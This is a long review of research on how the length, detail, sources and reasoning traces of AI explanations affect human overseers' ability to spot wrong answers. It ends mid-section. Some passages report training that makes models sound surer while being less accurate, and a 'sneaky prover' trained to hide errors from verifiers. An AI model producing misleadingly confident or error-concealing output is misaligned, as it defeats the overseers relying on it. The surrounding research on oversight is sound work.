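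The researchers also measured how confident each model was in its answers. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probability the model gave its chosen letter with those it gave the other letters. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Participants judged from the text alone, without seeing these numbers.

To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the estimates into groups of similar confidence and compared each group with the actual share of right answers:

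calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of estimates in the group) × |average confidence − share of answers that were right|

If people were 90% confident in a group of answers but only 60% were right, that group would have an error of 0.30. The researchers measured discrimination with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

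In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models write by default. People were worse than the models on both measures, as the table shows. (The columns for matched wording come from the second experiment.)

| | Calibration error: model | People, default explanations | People, matched wording | AUC: model | People, default explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
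| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

On the multiple-choice questions, people's errors came mainly from overconfidence. Part of this may be due to how the researchers chose the questions. They included about equal numbers of questions with low and high model confidence, which made the models less accurate than usual. GPT-4o, for example, got 85% of a large trivia sample right but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so someone who correctly expected its normal accuracy would have looked overconfident. This can't explain the low AUC, though, because AUC doesn't depend on how high someone's confidence is overall.

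The second experiment tested length. For each question, the researchers had the model write explanations that were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", each in a long version, a short version, and a version with no reasons, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, short ones had 24 to 34, and those without reasons had 9. The model chose its answer before writing any of them, so a longer explanation was no more likely to accompany a right answer.

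Steyvers and colleagues found that their 179 participants were more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and more confident after short ones than after a bare statement of certainty. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a real difference and no difference, was 25 for long against short explanations and over 100 for short explanations against the bare statement. The extra text lowered participants' threshold for accepting an answer but did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC, which measures this ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and the Bayes factor was about four to one in favour of no difference.

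Comparing long explanations with short ones tests the effect of length more cleanly, because going from 9 words to 24 also adds a reason where there was none. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for an effect, which can be strong even when the effect is small. Even the long explanations would fit in a single paragraph, so the experiment doesn't show whether confidence keeps rising when explanations run to several pages.

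Steyvers and colleagues think participants read the explanations only superficially and used length as a cue. They cite Goldberg and colleagues, who similarly found that people considered longer reviews of scientific papers more persuasive and informative even when the content was the same. Shallow reading would be understandable in the Steyvers study, since most participants knew little about the subjects. However, those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at spotting wrong answers (for GPT-3.5, an AUC of 0.600 against 0.579).

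### When the wording matches the model's confidence

Saying "I am sure" or "I am not sure" strongly affected people's confidence at every explanation length. The researchers had told the models how certain to sound, so this wording could be as misleading as length. But a model's real confidence is a fairly good guide to whether it's right, so wording that reflects it should help people judge its answers.

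Steyvers and colleagues reused the ratings from the second experiment to estimate how much it would help to match an explanation's wording to the model's confidence. They set a rule for each model. For GPT-3.5, an explanation should be "not sure" when the model's confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. They kept only the ratings where the wording fit the rule. In those ratings, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models.

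These gains are probably somewhat too large, because the researchers picked the cut-off points that worked best on the same ratings. But the average AUC over all the cut-off points they tried for GPT-3.5 was still 0.649, compared with 0.589 for default explanations. Improvements were similar in a further experiment with 81 people and less formulaic wording. No participant used a system that adjusted its wording during use, so we don't know whether people would keep paying attention to "I am not sure" after reading it hundreds of times.

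Matched wording did not make people more accurate when they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's answer. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know the right one. When they replaced the model's answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording is therefore more useful to an overseer who can reject an answer or pass it to a specialist than to one who has to supply a better answer.

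### How explanations, sources and contradictions differ

The main experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* compared explanations with links to sources. The researchers gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions, chosen because fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered them correctly. Each question came with an answer from an invented AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer appeared alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links, or with both. The first two rows of the table show how often participants gave the same answer as Theta, and the last two show discrimination and the acceptance threshold, calculated from those rates.

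| | Answer alone | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| d′ | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| c | −0.61 | −0.86 | −0.55 | −0.79 |

The negative values of d′ mean that people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, which is unsurprising given how misleading the questions were. Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. They slightly improved people's ability to tell the two apart, but their larger effect was to lower the threshold for agreeing. Sources improved this ability by about half a standard deviation and hardly changed the threshold.

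Participants also couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones. They rated how well each response justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7, and explanations without sources averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also made people less curious, so they wrote fewer questions that might have exposed an error. When Theta gave a wrong answer alone, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, but only 28% did when the wrong answer came with an explanation.

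Sources may help partly because they give people something outside the AI's text to compare it with. When Theta's answer was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened at least one link, compared with 24% if they opened none. They also spent about twice as long on the question when they opened a link. Participants chose whether to click, so the more careful ones may account for some of this difference. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, yet links raised people's confidence even in wrong answers, from 4.92 to 5.43 on a 7-point scale. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. Irrelevant or invented links could plausibly raise confidence without giving people any way to find the error.

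Some explanations contradicted themselves. Theta answered yes when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million out of 430 million, which is roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it did not. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not planted them, so those three questions may have differed in other ways too. Detail made people more likely to accept wrong answers in general, but in these three cases it also included evidence that the answer was wrong, which a bare answer would not have done.

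### Is there a best length?

A medium-length explanation might work best if too little text gives an overseer nothing to check and too much tires them. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, predicted this and found some support for it. They gave 24 professionals 15 items from a version of the Watson–Glaser test, a critical-thinking test that employers use in hiring. Each item came with a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion from GPT-5, and participants judged whether the response was correct. Eight responses were correct and seven were wrong. The researchers divided the responses, which ranged from 42 to 150 words, into short, medium and long thirds. The table gives the estimated rates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

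| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses rejected | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Right responses accepted | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

Taken at face value, this is a large effect. Participants caught wrong responses about twice as often at medium length and accepted right ones at least as often, so they must have become better at telling right from wrong responses. By the usual formula, d′ would be about −0.1 for short responses, 1.0 for medium and 0.3 for long. Steyvers and colleagues compared a similar range of lengths but found no comparable effect.

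The evidence for a best length is weak, however. The confidence intervals for wrong responses overlap, so the true difference between medium and the other lengths could be small. More importantly, there were only seven wrong responses, an average of two or three per length. Each item came in a single length, whereas Steyvers and colleagues showed the same question at several lengths to different people. If one or two of the medium-length responses contained an obvious mistake, the results would look the same. The statistical model allowed for some items being harder than others, but it can't reliably separate difficulty from length with so few items. Recruiting more participants wouldn't help, because they would all judge the same seven wrong responses.

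The mistakes were also unusual because the researchers left GPT-5's reasoning intact and changed only the conclusion. A participant could find the error by noticing that the last line didn't follow from the rest, and some wrote that the analysis seemed fine until a switch at the end. These mistakes resemble the contradiction about Brazil more than the broken refund code, where the agent may start from a wrong rule and reason consistently from it. Length could affect how easily people notice a mismatch at the end of a text without having the same effect on how easily they notice an error in the middle.

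A better experiment would present each response at several lengths, put errors in different places, and record reading time. Until someone runs it, there is no good reason to tell designers to aim for 70 words.

### How training can make answers longer

The length of an AI's explanation depends partly on what people liked in earlier ones. Many developers train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer longer answers, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, and the chat model learns to write more. Steyvers and colleagues suggest this as one reason why default explanations are more convincing than they should be. If they are right, training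 optimises explanations for length, the same shallow cue that misleads the overseer.

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) summarises the early evidence on answer length. In 2024 Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length, and this reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF normally brings over training on example answers, so much of that apparent improvement came from longer answers. GPT-4 was also biased towards longer answers when used as a judge, which skewed automatic evaluations. When Dubois and colleagues corrected one such evaluation for length, its agreement with a public ranking of chatbots rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

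Training against a reward model can still make answers longer when developers do nothing to prevent it. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training of this kind doubled the average answer of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A corrected method raised the model's score on a chat benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8 while keeping the average at 1,178 tokens, so answers can improve without getting much longer.

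Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. It compared a wrong answer to each problem with a right answer of similar length (about 170 words) and with a padded version of the right answer (about 480 words). A reward model that ignored length would prefer the right answer equally often whether or not it was padded, but none of the five did. An older model could barely tell right from wrong at normal length and did much better when the right answer was padded. Several newer ones chose the right answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

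Fein and colleagues also found a bias against expressions of doubt, which may matter more to overseers. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front of it. Adding such doubt to right answers reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Training against these reward models would tend to remove expressions of doubt, which helped people judge answers in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

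Penalising length alone can make this worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward that fell as its answers got longer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence while getting fewer trivia questions right, so its tone would be more misleading to an overseer. Training without the penalty caused neither the rise in confidence nor the drop in accuracy. The researchers think the reward model favoured both length and confidence, so when the Llama model could no longer gain reward by writing more, it gained it by sounding surer.

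These 2026 experiments tested reward models and the chat models trained on them, so they don't show whether human raters still prefer longer answers as much as they used to. They do give developers a reason to measure more than word counts. Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published methods for correcting biases in reward models and found that none had enough published evidence to show it had removed a bias instead of replacing it with another. They recommend measuring how confident, flattering, long and correct the trained model's answers are.

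## When more detail makes an answer easier to check

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident, probably because most participants read them without checking anything. Someone who does check may benefit more from the same text. Extra detail can increase or reduce the time and effort needed to find out whether an output is right.

Suppose the coding agent adds a record of a test order in which a customer used a discount. The programmer can check the refund against the shop's rule in a minute, whereas setting up such an order themselves might take 15 minutes. Two pages about how carefully the agent rewrote the code would take longer to read, and the programmer would still have to set up and check a test order.

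### Accepting an answer to save effort

Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, and some researchers blamed mental biases that are hard to avoid. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue instead that people often choose to accept an answer unchecked. Solving the task alone or verifying the AI's answer takes effort, and people weigh that effort, though not necessarily consciously, against what a right answer is worth to them. If so, an explanation should reduce overreliance only when it makes verifying much less work.

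In many earlier experiments, more detail didn't make the AI's answer easier to check. In one, people judged the nutritional content of a meal from a photo, and the AI explained its answer by listing the ingredients. Estimating each ingredient and adding them up takes about as much effort as judging the whole meal, so the explanation didn't save people any work.

To vary the effort directly, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 731 people mazes on a computer. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

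The table gives the main comparisons. A positive number means that people accepted more wrong suggestions under the first condition than under the second.

| Comparison | Maze | Estimated difference (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only, against highlighted path | Small (10 × 10) | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Suggestion only, against highlighted path | Medium (25 × 25) | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
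| Suggestion only, against highlighted path | Large (50 × 50) | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Written directions, against highlighted path | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Written directions, against highlighted path | Large | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Bonus of 1 cent, against 50 cents | Large | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

These estimates are probably log-odds, the usual scale for accept-or-reject data. If so, people's odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in a large maze were almost six times as high without the path as with it. In small mazes the path made no clear difference, since people could solve those at a glance.

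The written directions described the same path in words ("left, up, right" and so on), with one word for each step. People who got them accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who got no explanation. The directions contained everything needed to find the error, but following them through the maze took so much work that most of the benefit disappeared. Unlike the long explanations in other experiments, they didn't increase overreliance, which may be because a list of turns has no fluent argument to persuade people.

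A smaller exploratory experiment tested two more versions of the highlighted path in large mazes. One, shown to 16 people, stopped at the wall the AI had crossed. The other continued in blue after the wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. People did at least as well with the path that stopped as with the full highlight, so detail after the first mistake was apparently of little use to them. But the researchers could draw these paths only because they knew where the mistake was, and a coding agent that knew which line was broken could simply fix it.

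In the bonus comparison, people also checked more when a right answer was worth more to them. In the last experiment, 76 people could give up some of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. The explanations they valued more were the ones that had reduced overreliance in the other experiments. In an earlier study, people disliked the designs that helped them most, but those designs worked by making people think harder, whereas the highlighted path saved them effort.

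These results show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but a maze is a very favourable case. Anyone can see when a path crosses a wall, and in these experiments every wrong suggestion came with a path that crossed one. An explanation of a broken refund fix may contain no visible fault, or may contain one that only someone who knows the shop's rules would notice.

### Detail that settles the question

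Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Their standard for "help" is strict. It requires complementary performance, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

They compare a good explanation to a certificate in computer science. For example, it can take an enormous amount of searching to find a way to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anybody can check a proposed colouring by looking at each connection once. A path through a maze is also easier to check than to find. A good explanation likewise lets a person quickly check an answer that the AI found through a slow search.

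Perfect verification would be worth a lot. If the AI is right with probability *a*, and the person can always tell when it is wrong and then solves the task alone with probability *h* of being right, then together they are right with probability

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

With the maze figures this gives 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.835 = 0.967, far above what the person or the AI achieves alone. This assumes that the mazes the AI gets wrong are no harder for people than the others. Verification adds little if the AI is usually wrong. In Fok and Weld's example, a person who is right 80% of the time alone would reach only 82% with help from an AI that is right 10% of the time.

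The detail needed to verify an answer depends on the question. Fok and Weld suggest that highlighting 90% of the path through a maze might still save enough effort to help. They then imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the closest. A path to the recommended exit would no longer help much, because another exit might be closer. Showing the shortest paths to all three exits would let the person compare them. Likewise, a programmer who wants to know whether refunds work for every kind of order needs more than one test order.

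Many explanations instead show which facts weighed most in the AI's decision, for example by highlighting the words in a film review that led it to call the review positive. Such an explanation can look reasonable even when the answer is wrong, because a review can contain the highlighted praise and still reach a negative verdict. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, and someone who notices the bad reason may reject the right answer.

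As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that in five of these, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. All five showed complementary performance, meaning that people and the AI did better together than either did alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no complementary performance. The remaining three did, but they also showed it when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

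The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already available, and it is not always obvious which explanations allow verification. They count written reasons as allowing it for trivia questions but not for logical reasoning. Yet in a 2026 experiment with LSAT questions, which also test logical reasoning, people who read a language model's explanations were much more accurate than people who saw only its prediction. The two findings use different standards, since explanations can improve people's accuracy without making them more accurate than both the AI alone and people working alone. Still, it seems safer to treat verifiability as a matter of degree, as Fok and Weld do elsewhere in the paper.

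Whether more detail makes an answer easier to check also depends on what the reader knows. Fok and Weld draw on research into how groups solve problems, where a member with the right answer can convince the others only if they know enough to recognise it as right. Similarly, a record of a test order lets a programmer verify the refund only if they know the shop's rule.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* found a similar contrast with text. People who got an AI-written explanation as well as a PDF to check AI answers against relied on the answers more and missed more errors than people who had only the PDF. People who got a tool that gathered information without recommending a verdict relied on the answers less. The AI-written explanations also raised reliance on answers that the AI had produced by combining several pieces of information. The researchers suggest that participants may have wanted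 to avoid the effort of checking these answers, as the cost-benefit account would predict.

### A model of when checking pays

The argument so far can be put into a simple formula. Checking an output is worth the time when

p × q × L > c

In this inequality, p is the chance that the output is wrong, q is the chance that checking exposes the error, L is the loss from an error the overseer misses, and c is the time checking takes. The left side is the expected loss that checking prevents. The numbers below are invented.

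Suppose a missed error takes 60 minutes to repair. A novice finds half of the errors in 2 minutes with a short explanation, and 80% in 6 minutes with a long one. An expert finds 75% with the short explanation and 80% with the long one. The table shows how many minutes each kind of check saves on average. This is p × q × L − c, where p is the chance that the answer contains an error, q is the share of errors the check finds, L is the repair time and c is the checking time.

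| Chance that the output is wrong | Novice, short | Expert, short | Either, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.5 | 0.25 | −3.6 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 2.5 | −1.2 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 7.0 | 11.5 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 13.0 | 20.5 | 18.0 |

With the long explanation, the novice finds an extra 30% of errors but spends an extra 4 minutes. If p is the probability that the answer contains an error, and finding the error saves 60 minutes, the long explanation is better when p × 0.3 × 60 > 4, or when p is above about 0.22. The short explanation is better when p is between about 0.07 and 0.22, and below that the novice saves time by not checking.

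The expert finds only an extra 5% of errors with the long explanation. Even if every output were wrong, the long explanation would save 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes but add 4, so the expert loses time at any error rate.

This looks like the expertise reversal effect, but nothing in the model overloads the expert's working memory. The expert catches slightly more errors with the long explanation (80% instead of 75%), but the gain isn't worth the extra time. An experiment that found experts work better with short explanations would need to measure time and accuracy separately to show whether the extra text confused them or only slowed them down.

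The result also depends on how much time a missed error wastes. If it wastes 600 minutes instead of 60, the long explanation is better for the novice once p exceeds about 2%, and for the expert once p exceeds about 13%. A shop that could lose a lot of money through wrong refunds might sensibly ask even its experts to read the long version.

Checking is hard to justify when an AI is very accurate. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a 2-minute check that finds half of the errors saves time overall only when a missed error wastes more than 400 minutes. Fok and Weld would rather judge people's reliance by their strategy than by the outcome, since someone who accepts a wrong answer from an AI that is almost always right may have followed a good strategy. Both the strategy and the outcome matter to an organisation, because overseers who sensibly stop checking will also stop catching the rare errors they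 are there to catch.

The model leaves out several things that could change its conclusions. Checking can lead an overseer to reject a correct output, which also does harm. A long explanation can persuade as well as inform. If it persuaded the novice to drop their doubts, and they found only 55% of errors with it instead of 80%, it would never be worth reading for them either. Overseers also have to guess p. Someone who thinks the AI is wrong 5% of the time when the real figure is 30% will skip checks that would have been worthwhile.

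The person who spends time checking may also not be the one harmed by a missed error. The programmer spends the 6 minutes, but the shop's customers get the wrong refunds. An overseer who bears theburden of every check but not the harm from every missed error will check less than is best for the shop, even with perfect knowledge of p and q. The 50-cent bonus in the maze experiment reduced overreliance by giving participants a larger stake in the result. An organisation may therefore do as well by changing what overseers gain from catching errors as by changing the explanation.

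### Earlier experiments on how much to show

Researchers were asking how much an AI system should explain well before language models wrote the explanations. In *Too much, too little, or just right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished an explanation's soundness (whether everything in it is true of the system) from its completeness (whether it covers all of the system). They found that completeness mattered more for how well users understood the system. Users who got certain kinds of additional information also thought that paying attention to the explanations was more worth the effort. Reading a longer explanation takes more effort, but people may accept this when they feel they are learning something useful.

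Kulesza and colleagues later recommended that explanations for non-experts should be sound and complete, build up over repeated use, and not overwhelm the reader. People who got explanations written this way understood the system better than people whose explanations were less sound and complete. However, making an explanation more complete also tends to make it more overwhelming, and the advice doesn't cover how to balance the two.

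The amount of detail can vary in several ways, even in a very simple explanation. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage and colleagues (2019) enlarged explanations made of if-then rules by adding rules or by making each rule's conclusion longer. They also varied what they call cognitive chunks, which are combinations of conditions that recur in the rules. In an example from an earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), the weather counts as "windy" if an imaginary alien is checking the news or coughing. Later rules can then use "windy" instead of repeating both conditions.

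Naming a new concept makes the rules shorter but gives the reader one more idea to hold in mind. The 2018 version predicted that adding such concepts would slow people down because they would have more lines to read. The 2019 version predicted that naming a combination would be faster than spelling it out each time. Both predictions are reasonable, and counting words can't show which is right. A programmer who knows what "net price" means will check a rule faster if it uses the term than if it spells out the meaning, but a newcomer may have to look the term up.

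*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest evidence that showing people how a model works can do harm. Its experiments, with 3,800 participants, compared models that made identical predictions but differed in how many facts they used and whether people could see how they worked. People who saw the workings of a model that used few facts were better at predicting what it would do, but no better at following its predictions when that would have helped them. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

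In the terms of the model above, more detail lowered q and raised c, so it would leave anyone worse off, unlike the expert who only loses time. But the extra detail was about how the model calculated its predictions, which Fok and Weld class as detail that doesn't allow verification. Knowing how a model predicts flat prices does little to help people judge what a particular flat is worth. The experiments are good evidence against assuming that transparency helps people catch errors, but weaker evidence against adding a test result or a source that bears on the answer itself.

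### Training models to write answers that are easy to check

Developers can also train a model so that its answers are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first trained a model from the GPT-4 family without this aim, rewarding it only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), these judges made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from less heavily trained models.

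The remedy is a game between two models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether they are right. Training goes in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples with known answers.
2. The prover is told to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". As a helpful prover it earns reward for right solutions that convince the verifier, and as a sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convince it.
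3. The new solutions, including the successful tricks, go into the verifier's training examples for the next round.

The verifier, a small model, gradually becomes harder to fool, so the helpful prover has to write solutions that the verifier can follow. In an example that OpenAI published, Aliya is three, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The task is to find the father's age. Before the training, the prover multiplied twice and gave the answer. After five rounds of training, it restated each fact from the problem just before using it. The solution was longer, but a reader could check each line without looking back at the question.

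Kirchner and colleagues then asked 75 people to judge solutions from different stages of training, half of them right and half wrong, again within 45 seconds. People became faster and more accurate as the rounds went on. By the end they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the original model, although the prover now solved many more problems. Training against a small model had thus made the text easier for people to check too, which the researchers had not taken for granted. Because of the 45-second limit, the experiment can't show whether people with ten minutes would have judged the unreadable solutions equally well.

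The game worked well only when the verifier was trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the prover. A verifier ten times smaller than that range led to empty, repetitive text, while one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that people found hard to read. The researchers could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems, but the second result makes sense because a verifier as capable as the prover needs little spelled out.

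The method improved the model's accuracy only about half as much as training for correct answers alone, a shortfall the researchers call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at about 60% and 80%. The tradeoff may still be worthwhile if people can judge the less accurate model's outputs better, but an overseer with plenty of time would probably prefer the more accurate model.

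Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by splitting the job between two models, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. One model, the solver, learns only to get right answers. The other, the translator, rewrites each solution so that a verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. The translator earns reward for convincing the verifier when the solver's answer is right and loses reward for convincing it when the answer is wrong. The table gives the accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

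| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained only for right answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so the tax almost vanished. Its solutions also seemed to become shorter and better organised as training continued. But Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check them more easily, and they used small, old models. They also acknowledge that the ordinary game may have done so badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing its proof.

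Both versions of the game need problems with known answers for training, and nobody has such answers for most of the work that overseers check. The sneaky prover's mistakes also became subtler over the rounds, and people in a pilot study caught fewer of them. Only ten people took part, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may have caught fewer mistakes because they were tired. If the effect is real, the procedure that produces checkable solutions also produces a model that is good at hiding errors from people.

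Shorter solutions aren't always easier to check. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) compared 12 strong models by giving weak models the first part of each one's reasoning and measuring how often they could finish the problem correctly. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, wrote fairly concisely and ranked 11th. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which wrote long and repetitive reasoning, ranked first. Across all the models, higher accuracy went with slightly less useful reasoning, even after adjusting for length. People may benefit less from long reasoning than weak models do, because repetition bores them. But a capable model can evidently leave out steps that a weaker reader needs, and a reader who can't fill in a missing step can't check it.

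### A proof with 17 million lines

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that versions in ordinary writing ran to more than 250,000 pages. At one page a minute, eight hours a day, it would take about a year and a half just to read that many pages.

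Yet mathematicians knew within a day that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that several independent programs checked the steps. People only had to make sure that the formal statement really was the Riemann hypothesis, and experts had already examined that statement carefully in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two other programs confirmed that the proof ended in exactly this statement.

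A computer needs only some more running time to check another million lines, but leaving out a single step would make the check fail, so it should be given every step. The people overseeing the result needed a short statement and good reasons to trust the checking programs. A programmer could do something similar with refunds by writing the shop's rule as a formal statement and asking the agent for a proof that the code obeys it. They would then have to check the rule instead of the code, though the proof would not catch a mistake in the rule.

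People could know that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was true without understanding why. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes attempts to make the argument readable. Within a week of the announcement, a team at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite it in two shorter editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and one for human readers that proves the same theorems in about 300,000. With help from AI models, Rubinstein also wrote a 265-page guide, which still takes thirteen steps of the argument as given.

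## Reasoning traces shown in full, summarised or withheld

The reasoning trace is usually the fullest written account of how a model got its answer. A company can show overseers the whole trace, a summary of it, or only the answer.

### How traces, summaries and justifications differ

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on what it has already written. Reasoning models use this by writing intermediate steps before they answer. On the refund problem, the coding agent might write that the totals look wrong for discounted orders, suspect a rounding error, find that the rounding is fine, and only then look at where the code subtracts the discount. Developers mainly reward the model for a good final answer, so training favours whatever reasoning is most useful for getting one, as OpenAI explained in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). This process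 does nothing to make the trace easy for people to read.

In the refund example, a summary would probably mention the discount and leave out the rounding, while a justification would argue for the fix without retracing the search. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, had a model write both from the same traces. For a summary, they asked it to condense the trace to under 100 words. For a justification, they told it that its answer was correct and asked for a detailed explanation. They did this only with correct answers, but a product that gave the model this instruction for every answer would get equally supportive explanations of wrong ones.

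OpenAI's GPT-5 gives users only summaries of its reasoning, while its open model gpt-oss-20b shows the full trace, as Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) note in *Explaining Too Much?*. A company might withhold full traces because they are long and may contain things it would never allow in an answer, since OpenAI describes the trace as a private space where the model isn't penalised for what it writes. Competitors could also use published traces to train their own models, as many developers have done with traces from DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model.

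Companies may also care about the impression visible reasoning makes. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot, and its visible "thinking" affected how much they trusted it and how empathetic they found it. These reasons have little to do with whether an overseer can spot a wrong answer.

### Traces that teach models well are hard to read

Bhambri and colleagues asked whether the traces most useful for training models are also the ones people find clearest. They trained four small models to answer questions about which events happened at the same time, using four kinds of text: R1's full traces, summaries, justifications, and short traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts. Three of the four models were most accurate when trained on R1's full traces.

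The researchers then recruited 100 people in four groups of 25. Each person read five questions with their answers and one kind of text, and rated the text from 1 to 5.

| | Full trace | Summary | Justification | Assembled by a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I could follow each step" | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| "There were no major gaps" | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

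People rated the full traces the least clear and by far the most demanding. They rated the program's traces the clearest, but those were among the least useful for training. A developer would therefore choose different traces for training an accurate model than for giving people readable text, which is a good argument for writing a separate text for people.

The ratings for gaps, however, should worry anyone who relies on summaries. Participants thought a summary of under 100 words had fewer gaps than the full trace, even though it left out most of what the model wrote. They couldn't know what was missing, so they were probably judging how smoothly one sentence led to the next. They only rated the texts, so the study doesn't show which kind would have helped them reject a wrong answer.

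### Law-school questions with and without the trace

Fernandes and colleagues tested all three options on 559 people. Each person answered ten LSAT-style logical reasoning questions with an AI chat window alongside. The AI was right on five of the ten, so anyone who copied every answer would score 5. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, some saw the full trace and could then press a button to reveal the answer, and the rest saw a short summary with the answer.

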